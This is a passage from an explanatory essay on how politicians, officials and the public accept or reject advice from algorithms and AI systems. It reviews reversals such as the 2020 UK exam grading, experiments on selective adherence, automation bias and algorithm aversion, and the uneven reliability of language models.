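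But the replacement policy suggests that the government was responding mainly to the pupils who had lost out. Each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's grade. The government could have withdrawn all of the algorithm's grades, including the generous ones, if it had decided they were worthless. It withdrew only the grades that pupils had reason to complain about, and largely gave up on preventing grade inflation. It may also have thought it unfair to take back good grades that pupils had already received.

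In the same month, the government proposed a new formula for how many homes each English council should plan for. The formula took the higher of a percentage of the area's existing homes and its projected growth in households, then increased that figure where houses were expensive compared with local earnings. The total came to about 337,000 homes a year. Many would have gone to suburban and rural areas in the south with Conservative MPs, who led the opposition. Critics called the formula a "mutant algorithm", Boris Johnson's phrase for the grading model. The government dropped it on 16 December 2020.

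Despite the nickname, the objection had little to do with machines, because the replacement was also a formula. It was the existing formula with 35% added to the figures for England's 20 largest cities and urban centres. The government also kept its national target of 300,000 homes a year, so the main change was where the homes would go. Critics made a reasonable argument about objectives when they said that building where prices were already high would draw growth away from the north and from disused urban land. But every city got the same 35% increase, whatever its circumstances, which looks more like a way to move the homes than an estimate of where people needed them.

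In 2017 Boston's public schools worked with researchers at MIT on an algorithm to set school start times. Officials wanted teenagers to start later, so that they would get more sleep, and young children to finish earlier. They also wanted to save money by having each bus serve more schools. In early December the district published a schedule that changed the start time at most schools. Some elementary schools would have run from 7:15 a.m. to 1:15 p.m. Parents protested that they could not leave work that early, and on 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan and left the old start times in place.

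The parents were objecting to their own losses, but those losses were also evidence of a fault in the program's objective, which seems to have given too little weight to parents' working hours and to the disruption of a sudden change. The old schedule had losers too, including teenagers who had to get up very early, but their families had already arranged their lives around it. A program that changes a whole system at once creates many new losers on the same day, and they have an obvious reason to organise.

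In all three cases, the officials in charge backed the output, then gave way when other people disliked it. The reversals are therefore weak evidence that officials reject whatever they personally dislike, and better evidence that advice can very quickly become harder to accept. They are also unrepresentative, because people remember reversals. Governments use formulas to share out school and health budgets every year, usually with much less attention.

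The grading case may have made public bodies less willing to use statistical models for fear of a backlash, a concern the Office for Statistics Regulation raised in *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models to award 2020 exam results*.

### The claimed duty to use better methods

One reply is that politicians have a duty to use the best methods available, whether or not they like the advice. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues for a "competence principle", under which it is presumptively unjust to take away people's liberty or property, or to seriously harm their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. If a program makes demonstrably better decisions than ministers do, a minister who ignores it is knowingly choosing a worse method. She would have a duty to consult the program and take its advice seriously, but not always to obey it. She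 could still reject the advice for an overriding reason, but losing her seat would not count as one.

A claim about what politicians ought to do can't refute a prediction about what they will do. But the prediction could become less accurate if enough voters came to accept the claim and punished politicians who didn't act on it.

The duty is strongest where people agree on the goal and can check the results, as they could in Meehl's comparisons. "Demonstrably better" has no agreed meaning when people dispute the goal. Coyle's Brookings essay cites emergency loans to businesses during the pandemic. Officials could agree on who qualified without deciding whether the aim was to save jobs or to get the loans repaid, but someone has to specify the aim for a computer program.

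In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that officials have no principled way to settle such questions in advance. He draws on a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who described how administrators work out their priorities while choosing between particular policies, rather than ranking their values first and then looking for the policy that best serves them. For instance, they find out how much they care about lower taxes compared with better schools by choosing between policies that offer different amounts of each. This fits the grading case well, since it was easy for 89% of respondents to support Ofqual's aims when nobody had seen which pupils would be worse off as a result.

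Even an accurate risk score can't determine how much risk justifies jail before trial. Narayanan describes a study by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that a defendant must pose an extremely high risk of serious crime to justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify such people. If they are right, a judge who releases a defendant despite an accurate high risk score may be acting on the public's values.

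The pupils who lost university places in 2020 knew what damage the machine had done. Their case counts against one reply a defender of the duty could make, that if nobody can tell which decision is best, nobody can show that the machine did any damage.

If politicians avoid disputes about goals, the people who build the program may settle them. Narayanan reports that algorithms for allocating donated organs have put utilitarian aims, such as saving the most lives, above other moral considerations, apparently with little public awareness or debate. A minister who overrode such a program might be protecting her own interests, or she might be the first elected politician to examine its objective.

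## Selective acceptance of advice that fits prior views

Selective adherence means following advice that matches one's prior beliefs or stereotypes and discounting advice that doesn't. It can result from motivated reasoning, in which a person judges evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, often without noticing. Such a person can sincerely find unwelcome advice weak, whereas a minister who rejects a program's advice to keep her seat may know that she is doing so for that reason. Selective adherence can also be good sense in someone who already knows a lot about the question.

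Suppose a program forecasts whether there will be a recession next year, and it is right 80% of the time whether or not one is coming. If it predicts a recession, a finance minister who thought a recession was as likely as not should now put the chance at 80%. A second minister has seen strong figures for hiring and new orders, and before seeing the forecast she puts the chance at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The program is four times as likely to predict a recession if one is coming (80%) as if one is not (20%), so Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, multiplies her odds by four. Her new odds are 4 to 19, a chance of about 17%, so she can reasonably still expect no recession.

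She can also reasonably trust the program less. Suppose she had thought the program equally likely to be 80% accurate or no better than a coin toss. Given her other evidence, an accurate program would predict a recession 23% of the time and a useless one 50% of the time. After the prediction, she should lower her estimate of the chance that the program is accurate from 50% to about 32%. So trusting a source less because of its conclusion isn't always a sign of bias.

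A minister would show a sign of bias if her hopes affected her response to a forecast on top of her expectations, for example if she multiplied her odds by four when the forecast suited her party and ignored it otherwise. This is hard to detect in real politics because ministers usually both hope and expect that their own policies will work. Experimenters have more control because they can attach the same score to different people, or ask a question whose answer is in the figures on the page.

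### Three Dutch experiments on teachers' contracts

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked 605 Dutch citizens to act as board members of a high school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens can face such a decision in real life.

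Participants saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each of three teachers, along with a score predicting how well that teacher would perform. The scores were 4, 6 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that consultants had. They told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the 4 always had a positive or mixed evaluation, and one of her colleagues had the negative one, so participants had to choose between following the score and following the personnel officer.

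Most participants followed the personnel officer. Only 11.5% dropped the teacher with the lowest score when the score came from the algorithm, and 11.9% when it came from consultants. Participants may have doubted the claim of 95% accuracy, or found a description of a teacher's work more convincing than a number. But they treated the consultants' scores almost the same way, so dislike of machines does not explain the result.

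The second experiment, with 904 citizens, repeated this comparison and added a test of selective adherence. For half the participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, a group that often faces negative stereotypes. The other half saw a typical Dutch surname. The scores and evaluations were the same under both names, so a participant weighing only the evidence would have had no reason to treat the teacher differently.

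The third experiment included 1,345 civil servants. The table shows how many participants in each experiment dropped the teacher with the lowest score. The comparisons of names include only participants of Dutch descent (792 in the second experiment and 1,203 in the third).

| | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
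| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

In the second experiment, participants were more likely to act on a low score when it belonged to the teacher with the Moroccan surname. The Moroccan-Dutch teacher was dropped by 47 participants, 12 more than dropped the Dutch one, and the odds were 1.5 times as high. The evidence is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which the researchers had planned because they predicted the direction, but not on the more usual two-sided test (p = 0.083).

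Most of the difference came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the scores, of whom 12.9% dropped the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% dropped the Dutch one. When the scores came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected an algorithm to make selective adherence worse, because its apparent neutrality could give people an excuse to act on a prejudice. They found no sign of this. The difference in bias between the two kinds of adviser could easily be chance (p = 0.147), so the experiment doesn't show that algorithms reduce the bias either. It is better evidence that people apply stereotypes to advice in general than that they apply them to machine advice.

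The experiment also cannot show why people behaved this way. Some participants may have wanted a reason to drop the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. Others may have sincerely believed the stereotype and thought the score confirmed it. The result is equally unfair to the teacher, but only the first group would have been engaging in motivated reasoning.

Civil servants were instead less likely to act on a low score when it belonged to the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, and less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute both results to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of fraud risk. The government had resigned over the scandal a few weeks before the survey, and a third of the participants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm.

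This explanation is plausible, but nobody surveyed the same civil servants before the scandal, so their answers can't be compared with earlier ones. The researchers also consider that civil servants may have training that helps them set prejudice aside, or may have wanted to look unprejudiced on a panel with links to the government. The task also differed, because every civil servant saw the version in which the lowest-scoring teacher had the best written evaluation, while some of the citizens saw a milder conflict.

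One comparison supports the researchers' explanation. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, not a significant difference. But these civil servants probably differ from their colleagues in other ways, and the comparison concerns distrust of algorithms rather than the teacher's name. If the scandal did change how civil servants treated the two names, nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

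### Partisans and AI policy advisers

Partisans may respond to a machine adviser according to how they think it will affect their opponents. Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated*, studied how liberals and conservatives feel about using AI in policy-making. Each group was more willing to accept AI, and considered it more impartial, when the policy in question leaned towards the other side. Neither group was consistently more favourable to AI. The researchers conclude that people want AI when it might disrupt a status quo they oppose.

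Part of this pattern may be reasonable, since someone who thinks a policy is bad has good reason to expect that any competent newcomer would improve it. But the same reasoning should make them just as keen on other outside advisers, and a seminar version of *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated* also reports that the pattern did not extend to academics or consultants. Perhaps people assume that human experts already have political loyalties, but that an AI might still support their side. The abstracts give no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the strength of the pattern is hard to judge.

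If people selectively accept machine advice that fits their prior views, a party's opinion of such advice may depend on whether it is in office. An opposition party could call for an AI review of the pension system, then lose interest in the review after winning the election and passing its own reform. *Ad Machina*, a preprint on handing government decisions to algorithms, starts from the related hypothesis that people would rather be governed by politicians from their own party than by AI, but that their support for AI depends on who currently holds office.

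*Artificial (Partisan) Intelligence?* found that users were less likely to consult or use an AI system when they thought its developers' political affiliations differed from their own. The researchers attributed this to a preference for one's own group, after finding that expectations of lower accuracy did not explain the effect.

Zhang and Rand, by contrast, traced Democrats' distrust of Republican advisers to a sincere belief that Republicans were worse at the task. The reason for distrust matters to a government that wants politicians of every party to use the same forecasting program. Publishing the program's record should help if partisans doubt its accuracy, but a good record may not make much difference if they dislike the people who made it.

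### Misreading a machine's record

Publishing a record also helps only if people read it correctly. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested this in two preregistered experiments, meaning that they had recorded their plans in advance. They showed German citizens small tables of results and asked which of two systems had done better. In one table, specialised clerks had processed some applications for parking permits and an AI had processed the rest:

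| | Satisfied applicants | Dissatisfied applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 |

The clerks satisfied more people in total, but they also handled more applications, so the right comparison is between rates. The AI did better, with 83% satisfied against 78% for the clerks. Some participants saw the numbers swapped, so that the clerks did better. Others saw the same numbers under the neutral labels "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". If attitudes to AI affected the answers only when a table mentioned AI, the researchers could rule out differences in skill with numbers as the explanation.

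The first experiment had 1,692 participants and used parking permits. When the right answer fitted participants' attitudes to AI very well, they were about 20 percentage points more likely to find it than people who saw neutral labels, and when it strongly conflicted, they were more than 20 points less likely. The second experiment, with 2,464 participants, found a similar effect in a comparison of self-driving and conventional cars. For forecasts of which prisoners would reoffend, people did worse when the results were unwelcome but no better when they were welcome.

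People who distrusted AI tended to miss its successes, and people who liked it tended to miss cases where the human experts had done better. An official who is enthusiastic about AI could therefore adopt a poor system after honestly misreading a report that showed its faults.

The participants' opinions about stricter government regulation mattered much less than their feelings about AI. These opinions made a clear difference only for the forecasts of reoffending, where an unwelcome result lowered the chance of a correct answer by up to 15 percentage points.

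These experiments separate hopes from expectations better than the Dutch ones, because participants only had to report what the table showed. Even so, participants who found the sums difficult may have guessed in line with what they already believed. This probably happened often in the parking experiment, where participants gave the right answer only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Hemesath and Tepe also point out that people may treat a table as a claim by an interested party, and give it less weight if they distrust the source. They suggest repeating the experiment with some tables attributed to an independent scientific body and others to a partisan think tank.

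### Danish councillors

Elected politicians make the same kind of mistake, at least with evidence about human services. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* describes a study of city councillors by a team that included Julian Christensen. In November 2014 the team invited all 2,445 councillors in Denmark to take part, and 954 did. Some compared parents' satisfaction with two schools, using invented figures of 84% for one and 75% for the other.

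When the schools were called A and B, about three-quarters of the councillors picked the right one. When one school was public and the other private, their answers depended on their views on private companies providing public services, a long-running dispute in Danish politics. Across this experiment and a similar one about road maintenance, 84% to 98% of those who received the most welcome result read it correctly, compared with 38% to 61% of those who received the least welcome result.

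The experiment shows a strong bias, but it can't show how many councillors fully took in a result they disliked. About half answered correctly when the evidence was unwelcome, but there were only two possible answers and no "don't know" option, so a councillor who ignored the table and guessed would have been right half the time.

In a third experiment, more evidence did not reduce the influence of the councillors' prior views. They saw one, three or five sets of figures on patients' recovery after injuries, all showing the same provider doing better. When that was the private provider, the gap in correct readings between the councillors who most and least wanted that answer grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 points with five. Those who liked the answer read the figures correctly more often as sets were added, while the others' accuracy hardly changed. A similar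 gap appeared when the public provider did better, but its growth was not statistically significant.

This is hard to explain as reasonable scepticism. A councillor with a strong prior belief might discount each new set of figures, but five sets should move her at least slightly further than one. The team also considered other explanations, including that the councillors had too many numbers to deal with and focused on the ones they liked.

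The team later gave the same tests to 1,006 ordinary Danes and found a bias of about the same size. Politicians have more practice with complicated information, but this did not seem to make them less biased. Christensen thought that politics "will probably never be a mechanical process based entirely on facts".

Christensen and Moynihan then tested whether requiring people to justify how they had read the evidence would reduce the bias. It did among members of the public, but politicians were resistant to it. The researchers lean towards the view that the job itself makes politicians resistant, though they had not designed the experiment to test this. Politicians spend much of their working lives defending positions they have already taken, so asking them for reasons may only lead them to defend the original mistake better. Another possible explanation is that people with strong political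 opinions are more likely to go into politics. That would predict that the requirement works least well on the members of the public who are most interested in politics, but it worked best on them.

### Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found politicians in Brazil who were much more open to evidence. The first experiment involved 764 officials, about half of them mayors, from 579 municipalities. Each official estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then give up tickets in a lottery, whose prize was a trip to the United States, to learn the result of a real study. On average they were willing to pay the equivalent of about $36.

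Officials who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, and moved further when the study was large, though about a quarter did not change their estimates at all. The researchers found little sign that officials interpreted the results selectively to hold on to their earlier views, or gave less weight to disappointing results than to encouraging ones, although these tests were not very precise. Some 42% of the officials said their municipality had already run a programme of this kind, so many of them would not have welcomed a disappointing result.

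The second experiment tested whether mayors would act on evidence. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their sample at a national conference and invited them to a 45-minute session on sending taxpayers reminder letters. The presenter described studies showing that such letters increase tax payments. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities whose mayors were not invited were using reminder letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used them by 10 percentage points, or roughly 4 points averaged across all invited mayors.

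Few mayors would have had a reason to dislike this advice, because reminder letters are cheap and simple and bring in money that a mayor can spend. The researchers chose the letters partly for this reason. Danish councillors, by contrast, had to say that a school or road contractor was doing well even though this supported the side they opposed in an old argument. Politicians may be fairly open to evidence, but much less so on matters where they have already taken a side.

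The second experiment also can't show whether the evidence persuaded the mayors or whether some of them simply trusted the session's organisers, who included the national association of municipalities. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any studies behind it might have had a similar effect.

Overall, these experiments suggest that politicians are less likely to accept conclusions they dislike, but sometimes do. The best evidence that they sometimes do is that Brazilian officials lowered their estimates after disappointing results. But a mayor loses nothing by changing an estimate on a tablet, and closing a programme she had promised to voters would be a much harder test.

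None of these experiments gave elected politicians unwelcome advice from a machine. The Danish and Brazilian politicians saw human-made evidence, and the people who received an algorithm's scores were citizens and civil servants. It therefore takes some guesswork to apply the results to a minister using a forecasting program. She might find the program easier to dismiss than a human adviser because doing so would not strain a working relationship, or harder because she could not attribute its advice to personal ambition.

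In *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis*, Bazzoli (2025) registered a plan to contact 13,000 Italian policymakers for an experiment, hoping that 1,000 to 1,300 would take part. Participants imagine that they have three months to develop a policy proposal and need a summary of the research. They choose eight times between two summaries that differ in price, delivery time and author (experts, an AI model, or an AI model supervised by experts). An AI summary might cost €250 and arrive the next day, while one by experts costs at least €1,000 and takes at least two weeks. Half of the participants learn that the AI has been validated against human experts' work.

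Policymakers' choices in the experiment can show how much money and time they would give up to have a summary written by a human. But they choose each summary without knowing its conclusion, so the experiment cannot show how they would treat an unwelcome one.

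## Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Selective adherence depends on the content of the advice. People may also trust or distrust advice just because it comes from a machine, and psychologists have found both reactions.

Automation bias is undue reliance on a machine, which includes following it despite contrary information and failing to look for such information. Algorithm appreciation, the opposite of algorithm aversion, is giving advice more weight when it is attributed to a machine than when it is attributed to a person. Unlike automation bias, which is a mistake by definition, appreciation can be sensible, because the extra weight may be justified.

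One person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. A caseworker might argue against buying a fraud-detection program, then follow its recommendations without opening the files once she has forty claims to clear by evening.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, as when a caseworker pays a fraudulent claim because the software did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker stops an honest claimant's benefit because the software flagged the claim.

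*Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid in a simulated flight task with people who did not. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, gives fuller results for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always right.

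The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The table shows the average number of correct responses.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 (implied by the total) |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

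Students with the aid failed to respond to 41% of the events it missed, compared with 3% for the other group. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

According to the abstract of the 1999 article, the students without the aid did better. They did on the 12 events where the aid failed, but the students with the aid did better overall. The aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points on events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on events where it failed. At those rates, the overall benefit would have disappeared if the aid had failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%, assuming the students still relied on it as much. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. An aid that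 prevents a dozen missed radio calls but causes one needless engine shutdown could still make flying more dangerous.

Trained pilots also made errors of commission. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Almost all of them shut down an engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

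In another simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots tended to remember seeing signs that they expected but that were not there. If caseworkers do the same, their accounts of a decision are poor evidence that they checked the software's recommendation.

### Possible causes of automation bias

Skitka and her colleagues proposed several causes. People may save effort by letting the computer watch for problems, or treat it as an authority that knows more than they do. They may also feel less responsible for a task they share with a computer, much as people clap less loudly in a group than alone. Aviation Today adds that pilots who have not been following events closely may doubt their own judgment before they doubt the machine.

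The student experiment gives only mixed support to these explanations. Students with the aid reported as much effort as the others and did no better at tracking the target, so the aid did not seem to free much of their attention. They may have stopped checking the gauges without realizing it. They also underrated the aid, estimating that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were, so overrating it can't explain why they followed it against gauges they knew were perfect. It seems more likely that many did not look at the gauges in time, or looked without taking in the reading.

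Following a machine's advice may also fail to protect an official from blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, found that Americans did not blame a judge less for a disastrous release when an algorithm had recommended it. But a judge could still feel less responsible after following the algorithm's recommendation.

### Aversion after seeing a machine make mistakes

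The psychologists Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published an influential study of algorithm aversion in 2015. As Logg and colleagues describe it, participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and forecasts made by themselves or another participant. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average, and they were more tolerant of human mistakes.

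The aversion in this study came from seeing the algorithm make mistakes. Participants who had not seen its record either preferred it or were indifferent, although other researchers often cite the study as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general. Reacting this way to mistakes is a problem for any government that wants to build trust in a forecasting program by publishing its record, because even an excellent record includes some.

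In a follow-up, Dietvorst and his co-authors found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, cite a similar effect when people can choose the algorithm's training method.

Officials who can change a program's forecast only slightly can still have a lot of control over the decision based on it. Suppose a program forecasts that 62% of jobseekers on a training scheme will find work, and an official can change this by up to five percentage points. Her forecast can't be far from the program's, so it can't be much less accurate. But if the government closes every scheme with a forecast below 60%, she can close this one by lowering its forecast to 57%.

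Sunstein and Gaffe also list five main causes of algorithm aversion:

- People want to make their own choices.
- They feel that a human being should make certain decisions, such as whether to grant asylum.
- They believe that some experts have knowledge that an algorithm lacks.
- They don't know why algorithms perform well.
- They forgive human errors more readily than an algorithm's errors.

Some of these can be good reasons. In a study that Sunstein and Gaffe cite, experienced IT support staff rejected an algorithm's recommendations when they expected them to cause wider problems in the company's systems. Wanting to choose for oneself is harmless in a traveller who enjoys planning her holiday, but a minister who acts on that desire is choosing for other people, who bear the consequences if she chooses badly.

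The law professor Andrew Keane Woods takes a harsher view in *Robophobia*, arguing that people are biased against machines and that this bias harms people. He cites studies in which patients preferred a human doctor even after researchers told them the machine was more effective. Woods thinks people ask whether a machine has any flaws when they should ask whether it does better than the current method.

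Some of Woods's other evidence is weaker. Arizona's governor shut down Uber's self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but made no policy changes in response to the 1,010 deaths in crashes with human drivers in 2018. Those totals don't show which kind of driver is more dangerous, because human drivers covered far more miles. Woods also uses Tesla's own figures, which show one crash per 3.34 million miles with its semi-autonomous features on, compared with one per 492,000 miles for American cars generally. But Tesla drivers choose when to turn these features on, and may do so mostly on easier roads.

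### Appreciation and its limits

Logg and her colleagues varied only the supposed source of the advice and found that people relied more on it when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The table shows the average weight on advice, on the scale from 0 to 1, in three of their experiments.

| Task | Advice from an algorithm | Advice from people |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a stranger's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
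| Forecasting a song's chart position | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The team asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

People can prefer a machine's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, the team told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. On average, participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. The most accurate weights would have been about 0.5 and 1.

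People's confidence in their own judgment explains part of this. When participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% preferred an algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own. A minister who rejects a program's forecast in favour of her own may therefore be confident in her own judgment rather than averse to algorithms.

Logg and colleagues found that experts were less willing than the public to take advice. They compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public on four forecasting questions, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. With advice from an algorithm, the public made more accurate forecasts than the professionals.

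That last result comes from only three forecasts, and the advice was poor for one of them. It gave a 12% chance that a government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and one did on 29 December. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that experts discount advice than that discounting it is always a mistake.

### Cadets at the US Military Academy

Soldiers have strong reasons to avoid trusting machines either too much or too little. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

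Their experiment compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, surveyed in 2025, with 702 members of the public. The public sample came from a 2024 study by Horowitz and Kahn, which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and her colleagues used only respondents who had attended university and were 25 or younger, to match the cadets.

Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they faced ten scenarios, each with only 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most scenarios, they gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was accurate and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested.

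Kahn and colleagues counted switching to a wrong AI recommendation as automation bias. They used only the five easier scenarios, in which participants could see enough to check the answer. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. The denominators appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, the chance of following it was about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets.

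The study counted not following correct AI advice as algorithm aversion, and found almost the same rate among the public (45.1%) and the cadets (44.4%). These figures probably overstate aversion. The paper describes an analysis of rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of rounds is close to the total for all easier scenarios with an AI adviser. If the analysis included all those rounds, a participant who was right from the start and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. About half of the recommendations were correct, so 45% of all rounds would mean that participants refused roughly 90% of the correct recommendations, which is implausibly high.

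The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still undergoing testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Neither group responded very differently to an AI than to a human analyst.

Kahn and her colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' lower automation bias, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to follow advice. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not adjust for everything that distinguishes people who choose a military academy.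 The surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT became popular in between.

Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study gives some support to the idea that knowledge of AI affects how people rely on it. They found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People with limited knowledge of AI were particularly at risk of automation bias, and those with more knowledge relied on AI more appropriately. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both test questions about AI correctly, so the study included very few well-informed people.

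### How the findings fit together

Dietvorst's participants became less willing to choose the algorithm after seeing it err. The students in the flight simulator also saw their aid make mistakes, and thought it less reliable than it was, but they kept following it. One likely reason for the difference is that Dietvorst's participants had time to choose whose forecasts to use, whereas the students already had the aid in front of them and were busy with a joystick. A committee could refuse to buy a good program after reading about its errors while overworked officials elsewhere in the same government follow a bad one.

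Expertise can make people rely less on machine advice, for good or bad reasons. The cadets were better at the aircraft task and followed fewer wrong recommendations, while the national security professionals ignored some advice that would have helped them. Expertise does not reliably prevent automation bias, since nearly all the pilots acted on the false fire warning. Ministers often have long experience of politics but little of epidemiology or statistics, so they may feel as confident as experts on questions where they would do better to take advice.

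Trust in algorithms also depends on the task. Sunstein and Gaffe cite a 2019 study in which people trusted algorithms less for tasks they considered subjective. Participants trusted algorithms for weather forecasts and driving directions, but preferred human advice on romantic partners. Public decisions often combine objective and subjective tasks. A minister may accept a program's estimate of how many patients a hospital closure would affect, but not its judgment that the closure is worthwhile.

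This explanation has exceptions. Logg's participants gave more weight to an algorithm even when predicting romantic attraction, but they were predicting a stranger's feelings, which may seem more like a factual question than choosing one's own partner does.

People may also judge advice differently when they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. People who had to accept or reject a recommendation generally preferred human advice, while those who only evaluated its content showed no significant preference. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.

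Logg's participants favoured the algorithm even when changing their own answers, which seems to contradict this. But their behaviour fits the finding about personal relevance, because a stranger's weight or a song's chart position mattered little to them beyond the chance of a small prize. A survey in which people rate an AI's policy proposals could therefore overestimate how many would follow its advice in a decision that affected their own lives.

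### Language models

The flight, forecasting and aircraft experiments used advisers that each had one narrow task. A language model can advise on almost anything, which makes it harder to learn when to trust it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) describes the abilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged". Leading systems could answer expert-level questions in science and mathematics, but struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

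A human adviser who can solve a hard problem can usually solve easier ones too. A minister who has seen an AI assistant explain a complicated tax treaty may reasonably expect it to copy figures correctly from a table, and stop checking. She could then make an error of commission without being lazy or thinking that machines are always right.

Kahn and colleagues add that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. They also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better models could therefore make people worse at catching the errors that remain. The final decisions could still improve. If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and officials catch half of its errors, 5% of decisions are wrong. With a system that is wrong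 in 2% of cases, only 2% of decisions are wrong even if officials catch none of the errors.

The stakes are higher with language models because so many people use the same few systems. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and they list risks to human autonomy among AI's systemic risks. A single fault in a popular assistant could mislead officials in many departments at once, and colleagues who checked the answer with the same assistant might get the same error.

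### Remedies

Warnings alone have not worked well. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid could make mistakes and that their gauges were always accurate, but most of them still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. The experiment did not test the aid without a warning, so the warning may have helped a little.

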